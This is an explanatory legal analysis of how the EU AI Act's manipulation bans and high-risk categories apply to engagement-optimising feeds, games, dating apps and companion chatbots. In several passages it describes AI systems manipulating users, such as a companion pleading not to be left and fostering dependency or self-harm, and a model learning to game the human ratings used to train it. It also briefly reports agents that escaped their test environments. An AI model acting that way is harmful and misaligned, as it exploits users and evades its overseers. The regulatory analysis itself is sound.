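| What an investigator must show | The design deceives people or otherwise distorts the choice | The feature tends to make use compulsive or excessive | The influence bypasses or impairs the ability to decide |
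| Useful evidence | Screens and the steps between them | Usage records and failed attempts to cut down | What the system responded to and what users could know |
| Example | A cancel button hidden behind five screens | An endless feed that people struggle to leave | An offer timed to a player's frustration |

The categories overlap. The proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission published in November 2026, would ban interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate" consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A dark pattern can therefore be manipulative without being deceptive, but it has to distort the consumer's choice.

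Addictive design is the newest of the legal terms. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, report that it first appeared in the operative provisions of EU legislation in autumn 2026, in the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's safety online. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, describes how the Digital Fairness Act would blacklist dark patterns but let users switch off addictive features. Treating the two differently makes some sense, because some adults may want an endless feed, but no user benefits from a hidden cancel button.

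Long use alone does not make a design addictive, since a good novel can also hold a reader for hours. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026) give a narrower test in *Breaking the extractive digital business model*, a paper for the digital rights network EDRi. They look for feedback loops and features that "impair people's ability to disengage" or to control how long they spend. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a service next month. Someone who answers five hours and then spends thirty may have trouble stopping, or may just be bad at predicting their own behaviour.

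*Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs* treats addictive designs as a subset of dark patterns, and Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat regard them as structurally manipulative. An openly displayed streak in a learning app is a counterexample to the first view. The number is accurate, the rule is simple and most learners can guess why the counter is there, but the streak may still bring someone back every night after they have decided to quit.

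*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) explains why existing law struggles with addictive design. That law deals with practices that impair individual decisions, while addictive design wears people down over time. Someone who decides 240 times to watch one more thirty-second clip has spent two hours, even if nothing distorted any single decision.

The proposal narrows this gap a little. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of decision consumer law protects. An authority could then examine a user's decision to keep scrolling, but under the general ban on deceptive interfaces the authority would still have to show that the design was likely to distort that decision.

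### Five hard cases

**A streak the user asked for.** A learner turns on a streak counter to help them practise every day. This is persuasion, because they chose the influence and know how it works. Carroll and colleagues similarly accept that someone could consent to a recommender influencing them to learn more maths. The streak can still become addictive if the learner later wants to stop but finds it hard to leave, and keeps opening the app at midnight to protect the count. If the counter returns after they turn it off, or misleading screens hide the off switch, the app also has a dark pattern.

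**A reminder timed to a moment of low self-control.** A language app sends its reminder at 23:30. The message is honest and easy to dismiss, so it is not an obvious dark pattern, and someone who stays up late may welcome it. But if the timing works because the user is too tired to resist, and they don't know this, it is manipulation on the hidden-influence account. A nightly reminder may also be addictive. The company could check whether late reminders work best on people who have set themselves a bedtime limit. Telling users "we write when you are tired" would end the secrecy, but the reminder would still be manipulative on Noggle's account if they gave in against their better judgement.

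**A reward shown as narrowly missed.** A game has a prize wheel with twenty equal slots and one jackpot. A fair wheel stops next to the jackpot on two spins in twenty, or 10%. If the game settles the result in advance and shows a near-miss on 40% of losing spins, it misleads players about how close they came. This is a manipulative dark pattern because it distorts the choice to spin again. If the wheel is fair, there is no deception, though it could still be addictive. An inspector would need the code or the logs, because a player who spins a few times cannot tell the two versions apart. A puzzle lost by one move is also deceptive if the game secretly raised the difficulty to produce that result.

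**A companion chatbot may say it will be sad if the user leaves.** The user can see this plea, so the hidden-influence account applies only to what the user does not know about why the chatbot wrote it. The other accounts fit better, because the plea makes leaving harder and may induce guilt that the situation does not warrant. The judgement that the plea is manipulative does not depend on whether an AI can be sad. If training favoured the line because it prolongs conversations, it would have done so whether or not the line was true. The philosopher Claudia Mills similarly describes manipulators as people who use reasons for their effect, so that a bad reason serves them as well as a good one. The judgement would change if the user had asked for a melodramatic character and understood the line as fiction. If the plea appears when the user tries to cancel a subscription, it may also be a dark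 pattern.

A fitness app might use a streak, learned timing and surprise badges to help someone reach their own goal of running three times a week. If the app explains its methods and the user agrees to them, this is persuasion. A good goal is not enough, because people can be manipulated for their own benefit. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to stay away from an abusive partner. He may be justified, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help her. Reminders that covertly target a runner's insecurities would likewise be manipulative even if the runner got fitter, and the streak would be addictive if it tended to make people run through injuries. The training target is a useful clue to whose goal the app serves. Training the app to maximise daily opens rewards reminders on rest days, whereas training it to maximise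 completion of the user's plan does not.

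## What the AI Act's bans on manipulation already cover

The two bans most relevant to engagement-optimising AI are Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting the vulnerabilities of certain groups. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority must show that a system meets every element of a ban, and there must be a plausible causal link between the elements.

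| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Putting an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Method | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The objective or the effect is to distort behaviour materially | The same |
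| Decision | The technique appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision, and the person decides differently as a result | No such element |
| Harm | Significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely | The same |

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, gives the fullest official interpretation of these elements. Like the later draft on high-risk systems, the guidelines do not bind the courts, but several of their examples closely resemble the video feed, the mobile game and the AI companion.

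### The technique or the vulnerability

Any one of the three techniques meets the technique requirement in (a). Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as images shown too briefly to notice. The European Commission also lists altering a user's sense of time in ways that cause "impatience and dependence", which might describe an endless feed. It adds that none of its examples is illegal unless the ban's other conditions are also met.

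Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Act does not define purposefully manipulative techniques, but the Commission interprets them as those designed to influence behaviour in ways that undermine a person's autonomy. They typically exploit people's biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden or intended, but the Commission's guidelines require neither. The Commission relies on recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, to include techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. A visible streak or a chatbot's plea not to leave could therefore qualify, although the Commission elsewhere describes manipulation as mostly covert.

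The ban also applies when a system learns to manipulate people without anyone intending it to. The Commission's examples are a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data and one that games the human ratings used to train it. Williams and colleagues produced the second behaviour in their experiment with simulated users. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm that is reasonably likely. It is unclear how an inspector would tell a learned technique from an incidental one, since a model that maximises watch time manipulates people only as a by-product of pursuing that goal.

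Under (b), the vulnerability must come from membership of one of the listed groups. A child is anyone under 18. A specific social or economic situation can be lasting, such as extreme poverty, or temporary, such as unemployment or heavy debt. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness may still breach (a), but the authority must then meet the extra test about informed decisions.

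### Distorted behaviour and informed decisions

Unlike classification under Annex III, the bans do not depend on a system's intended purpose. The European Commission distinguishes the objective of distorting behaviour from the purpose for which a provider offers a system, and notes that the manipulative objective rarely appears in instructions or sales material. The system may pursue that objective implicitly. So the maker of a language app could not defend a manipulative reminder by pointing out that the app is for learning Spanish.

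Under (a), the system must distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to decide, which the Commission takes to mean substantially reducing that ability. Wanting people to stay longer is therefore not in itself an objective of distorting their behaviour, just as it is not when a shop wants to influence what its customers do.

If an authority cannot show such an objective, it can rely on the system's effect. The effect need not have happened yet, as long as there is enough evidence that the system can produce it. The Commission takes this approach from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, under which a practice need only be likely to change an average consumer's decision. Authorities would normally consider the effect on an average member of the group that the system targets, but when a system tailors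 its influence to each person, they may examine its effect on particular individuals. Otherwise, a chatbot that manipulated only 2% of its users, like the one in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, could escape the ban because it did not manipulate the average user.

An informed decision requires knowing the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. Few people who use a ranked feed know all that, but their ignorance alone is not enough for a breach, because the technique itself must impair the decision.

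Under the Act's wording, the person must take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The Commission's guidelines paraphrase this to also cover behaving in a way that the person otherwise would not have. The broader wording suits an endless feed much better, because an authority would not have to identify a particular distorted decision. However, a court could insist on the Act's narrower wording.

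That difficulty is smaller under (b), which refers only to distorted behaviour. The Commission explains that children and other vulnerable people are less able to make informed decisions and cannot protect themselves as other people might.

### Significant harm and harm that accumulates

The harm must be significant, a requirement that would probably exclude most engagement systems from the bans. The Act does not define significant harm, but the European Commission reads it as a significant adverse effect on someone's physical or psychological health or financial interests. It suggests that authorities consider how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Short-term, reversible effects may be less significant unless they occur frequently.

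Harm that develops slowly still counts under the bans. The Commission writes that psychological harms "may accumulate over time and may not be immediately apparent", and that addictive design can foster anxiety and depression, which may lead to insomnia. It also states that the timing of the harm does not matter as long as the harm is reasonably likely to occur, and gives addiction-like behaviour as an example.

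But the harm has to accumulate in individual people, because the Commission requires the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". A feed that keeps one teenager awake for two extra hours a night for a year might meet that test, but one that takes four minutes of sleep from each of ten million adults probably would not, even though the adults lose far more sleep in total.

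Proving the cause is harder still. In an invented example, a randomised trial finds serious sleep problems in 6% of people who use an engagement-ranked feed and in 4% of people who see the same clips in date order. The ranking accounts for about a third of the cases in the first group, but nobody can tell which ones. The added risk to any one user is one in fifty, which hardly sounds "reasonably likely", even though it means 200,000 extra cases among ten million users.

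The guidelines give no minimum probability of harm, and they leave open whether an authority should assess the risk to each user or the total number of cases. Counting cases seems closer to the Act's preventive aim, and Article 5(1)(a) expressly mentions harm to groups. But it would also make the bans far broader, because almost any product with enough users will seriously harm someone.

The Commission would ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. Outside causes that the company could neither foresee nor control do not count. For example, a company may be unable to know that a user is becoming depressed because of events in their personal life. Engagement systems make it difficult to separate outside causes from harm caused by the app, since a person who is already unhappy may use an app more, and heavy use may then make them unhappier.

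### Lawful persuasion

The bans do not cover lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as being open about its aims, giving accurate information and leaving people free to choose. Personalised recommendations qualify if they are based on "transparent algorithms and user preferences and controls". Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it. A language app may use subliminal techniques to speed up learning if it does so openly and users freely agree.

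By contrast, the Commission considers it manipulative for a system to secretly infer consumers' emotions so that it can offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Article 5 bans this only if significant harm is also likely.

The Commission treats pursuing engagement as legitimate when it respects users' autonomy and children's safety and does not lead to significant harm. This would be of limited help to a product team deciding whether to launch a new reminder, because the reminder's legitimacy depends partly on harm that may take months to appear.

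### The feed, the game and the companion

**The short-video feed** is clearly an AI system in use, so the first element is present. Whether its technique is manipulative is debatable. Choosing clips that people like is not manipulative, but the model may have learned to show cliffhangers at bedtime or to alternate good clips with dull ones. If it did, and users had no explanation and no real control, an authority could plausibly argue that the technique was manipulative and distorted behaviour.

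For an adult user, the case would then probably fail on the harm requirement. Lost evenings matter, but the authority would need evidence of something like lasting insomnia or depression, and would have to link it to the ranking rather than to the clips themselves or to having a phone in bed.

Teenagers have stronger protection under Article 5(1)(b), which does not require proof that a system impaired their ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission describes AI systems that use addictive reinforcement schedules to keep young users dependent, and lists anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm among the possible results. It recommends a precautionary approach when the harm to children is uncertain. An authority would still have to show that a particular feed exploits young people's vulnerabilities, and a company could argue that its feed ranks clips for everyone in the same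 way. The best reply is that Article 5(1)(b) covers effects as well as objectives, so a feed need not single out teenagers if it makes use of their weaker self-control.

**The mobile game** most closely matches an example in the guidelines, where a game analyses each child's behaviour and uses AI to create "personalised and unpredictable rewards through addictive reinforcement schedules and dopamine-like loops". The rewards are meant to encourage excessive play and compulsive use. Possible consequences include addictive behaviour, lost sleep and worse results at school.

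The example combines personalisation, unpredictability, a design meant to be highly addictive, and serious harm, so it does not cover all random rewards for children. The Commission adds that the ban does not affect children's games in general. A treasure chest with fixed odds falls outside the ban because it does not involve AI. If the composite game adjusts its rewards to keep individual children playing, it is both personalised and unpredictable. Whether it breaks the ban would depend on how strongly it encourages compulsive play and how it affects the children.

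For adults, the case for applying the ban is again weakest on harm. An offer of an extra move, timed to a player's frustration, closely resembles the Commission's example of secretly inferring emotions to sell things. The distorted decision is also easier to identify than in a feed, because a purchase has a time and a price. But a €2 purchase is not significant harm, though thousands of euros spent over a year might be, especially if the player is in serious debt. Point (b) could also protect such a player because of their situation.

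Some lawyers think the bans catch much more of the games industry. *Banned AI*, an article Gauci wrote for gambling regulators, lists slot machines that show near-misses when a player's aversion to losing peaks, children's games that become harder at moments of high engagement and then sell a way past the obstacle, and a betting platform that predicts paydays and times its promotions to match. These are good examples of manipulative techniques, but Gauci summarises the harm condition without the word "significant", which makes the bans look easier to apply than they are. The payday example also needs to involve more than a salary, because having a payday is not a specific social or economic situation.

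The European Commission's examples include one AI companion that the ban covers and one that it does not. The first uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which may lead to serious harm such as suicidal behaviour. The second also has humanlike features, responds to emotions and makes users more engaged, but it avoids other manipulative practices and is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

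The two products could run on the same model with the same engagement target, but they differ in how they treat users and what happens to those users. A companion that says it will be sad if a lonely adult leaves may be using a manipulative technique, and (a) would apply if serious harm were likely. If the user were a child, (b) would apply. The Commission specifically warns about systems that simulate emotions, foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long those children stay.

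Evidence is easier to find for an AI companion than for a feed, because a companion influences users largely through messages. Chat logs can show it discouraging someone from seeing friends or encouraging self-harm. The provider would point to its safeguards and to other possible causes of harm in the user's life. Even so, the case under either ban would be among the strongest if a companion repeatedly encouraged a distressed user to hurt themselves, and among the weakest if it only took up too many of the user's evenings.

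### The argument that some dating apps are prohibited AI

In *Manipulative Matchmaking*, Taimur (2025) argues that dating apps such as Tinder and Hinge may break Article 5(1)(a). The apps earn money from users who stay, but a user who finds a partner has a reason to leave. Taimur says they therefore rely on unpredictable matches, game-like rewards, urgent notifications and rankings that users cannot inspect. Each feature may be harmless alone, but together, over months, they can wear down a person's ability to choose freely.

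Taimur's focus on combined effects is sound, since the guidelines allow for both combined techniques and harm that builds up. But Taimur makes one part of the case harder than necessary by requiring every technique to work outside conscious awareness. Under the guidelines, an urgent notification could qualify even if the user recognises it for what it is but cannot resist it.

Taimur also sets the bar for harm too low, describing the last element as an "adverse effect" or a credible likelihood of one, whereas the Act requires significant harm. Taimur cites research in which about 30% of dating-app users showed symptoms associated with addiction, along with more anxiety and poorer mental health. These associations cannot show how much harm the design causes, because anxious or lonely people may use dating apps more, as Taimur's own account of vulnerable users suggests.

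It is also unclear how much of the design is AI. A daily limit on likes is a fixed rule, charging extra to contact popular people is a pricing decision, and whether a swipe leads to a match depends partly on the other person. The AI system is mainly the part that ranks profiles and, in some apps, chooses notifications. An authority would need to show what that part contributes.

Taimur illustrates the problem with a class action against Match Group, which owns both apps. Users sued in the United States in February 2024, claiming that the company had designed its apps for compulsive use. In December 2024 the court sent the case to arbitration without ruling on those claims, so the case is an example of how to frame the allegation, not evidence that the allegation is true.

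The article makes a reasonable case that some dating apps use manipulative techniques, but not that the AI Act prohibits them. It would be stronger if it made a narrower claim, for example about an app that promised to show people their best matches while its model held those matches back from users it predicted would keep paying. That would be deceptive, and internal records could prove it, but the authority would still have to show significant harm.

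Taimur acknowledges many of these problems, including the difficulty of proving that a design caused a particular psychological harm, and proposes, among other remedies, presuming that AI dealing with intimacy, relationships or emotional data is high-risk. The burden of proof, which makes the ban so hard to use, would then shift to developers, who would have to show that their systems do not undermine autonomy or cause behavioural harm.

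### Enforcement since August 2026

Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2026. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a separate complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises. By early December 2026, no authority was known to have applied either manipulation ban, though a national investigation may have gone unreported.

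The first formal cases under the Act look unlikely to test its bans on manipulation. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the AI Office is preparing cases about AI agents that escaped their test environments. Those cases would rest on the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Four months without a known case is weak evidence that the bans do not work. Harm from engagement takes time to investigate, and some of the authorities were late. In March 2026, the Commission's list had national contact points for only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The AI Office's procedures were also unfinished in the autumn. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which various investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for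 fines, up to a maximum of ten years. No decision yet shows companies and users how much harm is significant or what evidence would prove it.

### Whether the bans make a high-risk label unnecessary

Opponents of a high-risk label can argue that the cases people worry about most are already illegal. On this view, a game that makes children play compulsively until their health suffers should be taken off the market, and requiring only risk assessments and documentation would be too lenient. 5Rights, in *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, welcomed the ban in those terms. The European Commission likewise concluded in May 2026 that the bans cover the most harmful addictive design.

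The bans also give companies some reason to act before anyone is hurt. In one of the European Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot encourages users to exercise dangerously, which the provider did not intend. The provider still breaks the ban if the chatbot can distort some users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and the provider has not taken suitable precautions. A cautious company would therefore test its chatbot even though no high-risk duty requires it to.

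This argument works best for products that come close to the threshold, which is high. Leiser warns in *Deceptive Design and Minors*, a report on manipulative design aimed at children, that it may be too high for systems that adapt to each user in real time, because clear harm or manipulation is hard to demonstrate. The European Commission also wants the bans interpreted narrowly, since they carry the largest fines. This is hard to reconcile with its call for precaution where children are concerned, and a company and a regulator could each quote its guidelines in their favour.

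Breaches are also hard to prove. An authority may need to know what a model learned, which users responded to it and what the company's own experiments found. The Act does not require companies to document any of this for a feed or game outside the high-risk list, and the guidelines only encourage them to take precautions with such systems. The bans are therefore hardest to apply to these systems, because authorities know least about them.

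The Act often pairs its other bans with high-risk duties for related systems that remain legal. Using AI to recognise emotions is illegal in workplaces and schools, apart from medical and safety uses, and high-risk in other settings. Credit scoring is high-risk when it does not amount to banned social scoring. The European Commission explains that the high-risk duties help to keep such systems from becoming prohibited ones. The manipulation bans have no similar duties attached. A game that falls just short of causing significant harm has no high-risk duties, and an AI companion in the same position mainly has to disclose that it is an AI.

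So the bans do not make a high-risk label redundant, but they do not show that one is needed either, because some of what falls below their threshold of significant harm is harmless and other EU laws cover some of the rest. Consumer law, for example, protects people from manipulative selling without requiring significant harm. A high-risk category below the bans would also be harder to define for manipulation than for emotion recognition, which an inspector can usually identify from what the system does. An entry for "manipulation that causes less than significant harm" would bring back the disputes about what counts as manipulation.

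## How a use becomes high-risk, and the attempts to add engagement systems

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if product safety law already requires an outside check on it, or if Annex III lists its use. Neither test depends on whether the system maximises engagement. A product that maximises engagement can still meet either test, usually because of another feature, such as a camera that reads faces.

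### Toys and medical chatbots

The product route applies to AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one. The products covered by the safety laws in Annex I include toys, medical devices, machinery and radio equipment. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the AI can be built into the product or supplied separately as an update, add-on or remote service. A doll that sends a child's questions to a chatbot on a distant server could therefore qualify.

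Whether the doll's chatbot is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a safety component. A safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. According to the Commission, AI that recommends music in a connected toy meets neither condition. But harm to health includes psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to do ordinary things, so a chatbot that might malfunction and tell a child to hurt themselves could reasonably be considered a safety component.

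Engagement systems fit this definition badly. If developers train a doll's chatbot to keep a child talking, and the child cannot put the doll down, the chatbot has not failed. The Commission's examples of failure include wrong outputs, loss of function and performance that drifts over time. The EU's Digital Omnibus has since added that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A toymaker could describe an engagement model in those terms. An authority could reply that compulsive use is a safety problem in a toy, but it would have to stretch "failure" to cover a system doing what its developers trained it to do.

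Some toymakers may check their own toys if they follow official standards, but in the Commission's view this choice does not change whether the Act classes the AI as high-risk. The composite mobile game does not become high-risk through EU toy law, because that law has long excluded computer games.

Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends largely on how it is marketed. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first annual review of the Act's lists, explains that a chatbot sold as a treatment for a specific mental health condition probably counts as a medical device. If medical device law requires an outside assessment, the chatbot is high-risk. A provider that sells much the same chatbot as a friend or a wellbeing aid can avoid both medical device law and the AI Act's high-risk duties, although a depressed person might use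 the two products in the same way. One member state asked whether therapy chatbots outside medical device law should be high-risk. The Commission answered that most do not fit any use currently listed in Annex III, and that it would collect more evidence.

### Listed uses that come close to engagement

Four of the eight areas in Annex III contain uses that touch engagement systems: biometrics, education, employment, and justice and democratic processes.

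The high-risk entry for **emotion recognition** covers much more than camera-based systems. The European Commission's draft lists a smartwatch that uses the wearer's voice and heart rate to detect sadness or boredom and then suggests ways to feel better. The watch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. The entry also covers intentions, so a headset game that tracked players' eyes to predict who was about to quit would seem to be high-risk.

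The Commission treats keystroke patterns as biometric data in one of its examples. A companion that infers sadness from the rhythm of a user's typing may therefore fall within the entry, while one that infers it from the words typed does not.

Under the **education** entries, whether a system is high-risk depends on its role in grades and access to courses, not on whether it tries to hold a pupil's attention. The draft excludes software that tracks pupils' engagement and reports it to teachers, and a learning companion that adapts lessons to help neurodivergent pupils "stay engaged and motivated". A similar assistant becomes high-risk if a teacher uses its reports to decide end-of-term grades.

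The entry on managing workers comes closest to regulating engagement techniques, because it covers AI that affects pay or allocates tasks according to people's behaviour. One of the Commission's examples is a ride-hailing platform whose model cuts the pay multiplier of slower or lower-rated drivers and gives bonuses to highly rated ones. Another is a system that withholds delivery slots from couriers who often decline jobs. But a notification that demand will be high in part of town is not high-risk if couriers can ignore it without penalty and the platform keeps no record of who did.

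If a platform used AI to vary each driver's bonus to keep drivers on the road longer, the system would be setting pay, so it would presumably be high-risk. A mobile game can vary its rewards in the same way, for the same reason, without any high-risk duties. There is a good argument for treating the two differently, since drivers depend on the platform for their income and players do not. But the entry shows that Annex III can cover personalised incentives without defining manipulation. This works because an inspector can easily tell when a system sets someone's pay.

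The entry on **influence on voting** might have covered feeds. It lists AI intended to affect the outcome of an election or how people vote. The Commission's draft includes recommenders built to target political advertising but excludes general ones that suggest political content among other things, even though these may influence political opinions in practice. EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026), a commentary from a network of organisations that support democracy, notes that the draft's test depends on intention and does not require proof that the influence works.

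The same test excludes a feed that shifts votes as a by-product of maximising watch time, however large the shift. The test is narrower than the Article 5 bans on manipulation, which can apply because of either a system's objective or its effect.

All these examples come from a draft, and no final version was known by early December 2026. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised final guidelines by the end of the year. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte (2026), notes that the Commission has no binding formal timetable and had already missed the original date of 2 February 2026. The exclusion of general recommenders could still change, though it follows fairly naturally from the words "intended to be used" in the Act itself.

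### The Article 6(3) exemption and profiling

A system can fall under a use in Annex III and still escape the high-risk duties. Article 6(3) exempts it if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
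- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, although the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. Nearly all personalised engagement systems do this, for example by estimating whether a particular player will come back tomorrow.

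The profiling rule only removes an exemption from systems whose use Annex III already lists, so profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. The composite video feed profiles all its users but remains in the lowest category, because choosing entertainment is not a listed use.

If legislators did list engagement systems, the rule would prevent almost all of them from using the exemption. A provider also could not avoid high-risk classification by showing that its product was harmless, since the Commission says that Article 6(3) involves no separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions. If the new entry covered "AI intended to maximise engagement", the provider of a crossword app that learned which puzzles each player enjoyed would have the same duties as the provider of a companion chatbot that pleaded with lonely people not to log off.

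The Commission can amend the four conditions by delegated act, but the profiling rule is not one of them, so any narrowing would have to be in the wording of the entry. The rule may also have a perverse effect. Nannini (2025) argues in *From Categorical to Contextual* that it favours opaque systems that avoid profiling over transparent personalisation.

### The 2023 amendment on recommender systems

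The European Parliament once voted to list some engagement systems as high-risk. It did so in its position on the draft Act, which it adopted on 14 June 2023, according to its minutes, *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023). The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Members were voting on the whole text, so the figures do not show how many wanted recommenders in it.

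According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), the new entry was point 8(ab) of Annex III, next to the entry on elections. As the legal publisher Chambers paraphrases it, the entry covered the systems that recommend user-generated content on social media platforms designated as very large under the Digital Services Act.

Of the four composite products, only the video feed could have qualified as high-risk, and only on a very large social media platform. A smaller platform using an identical model would not have qualified. Nor would a film service that recommends studio productions, because its users do not make the films.

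Deloitte (2023) quotes Parliament's reasoning that such platforms can strongly influence "safety online, the shaping of public opinion and discourse", elections and wider social concerns. Online safety could include harm from overuse, but compulsive use was not the main concern. The entry did not mention what a recommender was trained to maximise, so a platform would have had the same duties whether it ranked its feed for watch time or by users' stated values.

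Under Parliament's text, Deloitte explains, a listed system would be high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The final Act replaced that test with the four conditions and the profiling rule. If legislators copied the 2023 entry into today's Annex III, that entry would be stricter than the version Parliament voted for, because a platform could no longer argue that its personalised recommender was low-risk.

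Parliament and the Council dropped the entry during their negotiations. The most likely reason is overlap with the Digital Services Act, which already required very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their recommenders. Parliament had expected that complying with one law would help a platform comply with the other, and that the same authorities would enforce both for recommenders. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology industry association, argued during the talks that listing these systems would duplicate existing rules and add bureaucracy.

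An industry blog does not show why negotiators acted, but recital 118 of the final Act supports its explanation, noting that AI embedded in very large platforms is subject to the Digital Services Act's risk-management framework. That reasoning applies only to those platforms, so it gives no reason to leave out an AI companion or a game with two million users, neither of which the amendment covered.

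Brazil's legislators had a similar dispute, but theirs centred on free speech, whereas the objection in the EU was mainly about duplication. Drafts of Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, listed the algorithms that internet platforms use to recommend and distribute content as high-risk. Opposition senators objected, and the Senate removed the entry before passing the bill on 10 December 2024. The Senate's text leaves rules on AI that recommends or moderates content to separate legislation where those rules could affect freedom of expression. The bill then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025.

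### What the Commission can add without a new law

The Commission can change Annex III by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. This is much quicker than passing a law, but Article 7(1) limits such changes to uses within the areas Annex III already lists.

| Change | Who can make it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Add a use within one of the eight areas | The Commission, by delegated act | The risk must be at least equivalent to that of uses already listed |
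| Add a ninth area | Parliament and the Council, by new law | The Commission must review the areas by 2 August 2028 |
| Add a practice to the bans in Article 5 | Parliament and the Council, by new law | The Commission looks for especially harmful practices that existing law does not adequately cover |
| Add a product law to Annex I | Parliament and the Council, by new law | The annual review does not cover Annex I |

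An entry for engagement-optimising AI in general would span all eight areas rather than fit within one, so adding it would need a new law. Narrower entries might fit. The language app could fall under education, and a feed could fall under democratic processes, where Parliament put recommenders in 2023. The case for listing the feed would then have to concern its effects on elections more than on sleep or self-control.

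An AI companion is harder to fit under one of the Act's headings unless it reads voices or faces. Supporters of classing it as high-risk might try "essential private services", which now covers credit scoring and some insurance. The European Commission reads the headings with some flexibility, since it accepts that debt-collection software could fall under essential services or justice. But a paid virtual friend is very different from a loan or health insurance. The mobile game doesn't plausibly fit under any heading.

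As well as falling within a listed area, the use must pose a risk of harm equivalent to or greater than that of uses already listed. The criteria for judging this, in Article 7(2), include how widely people use the system and how much harm it could do. The Commission describes the threshold as "not merely technological novelty or public concern". Evidence from campaigners that parents are worried, or from a company that its users are satisfied, would not be enough on its own to decide whether a use is listed.

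The need for legislation is an obstacle, though lawmakers have already reopened the Act once. In May 2026 the Commission reported that the bans did not cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The Digital Omnibus, signed on 8 July, banned both. This was quick partly because the Omnibus happened to be under negotiation already, so lawmakers could add the bans to it. These uses were also much easier to define than harmful engagement.

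### The Commission's review of May 2026

Article 112(1) requires the Commission to check every year whether the bans and the uses in Annex III need amending. The first report came out on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. It drew on talks with member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

Many member states saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the guidelines had not been published. This is a sensible reason to wait, but it does not show that the uses left out of Annex III are safe.

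The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses. Companies sent 150 of them, associations 93, civil society groups 56 and consumer organisations 5. Around 20% of respondents (roughly 110) suggested new uses, broader versions of existing ones or new areas. The European Commission describes a "substantial number" of the others as finding the list adequate but, according to a footnote, it counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied. The responses are therefore a poor measure of support for the present list and more useful as a record of the concerns of those who answered.

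The Commission's third source was a set of 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. They came from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which gathers them mostly from news coverage. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% of the total, and around a third of those concerned areas in Annex III. It flagged sexual deepfakes, scams and political disinformation as problems from this exercise, but not addictive design.

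That absence means little, because a news report needs an event, such as a fake video or a wrongful arrest, and a teenager sleeping badly for a year is not one. The Commission itself warns that the database is incomplete and unverified, and that its short summaries often contain too little detail to classify a case.

In the consultation, several respondents asked how the Act classifies AI that enables **addictive design**. The Commission answered in the part of the report on the bans. It concluded that Article 5 already covers the most harmful instances and that consumer law and the Digital Services Act may cover others, whether or not they involve AI. It called addictive design "an important area of concern" and marked it for monitoring.

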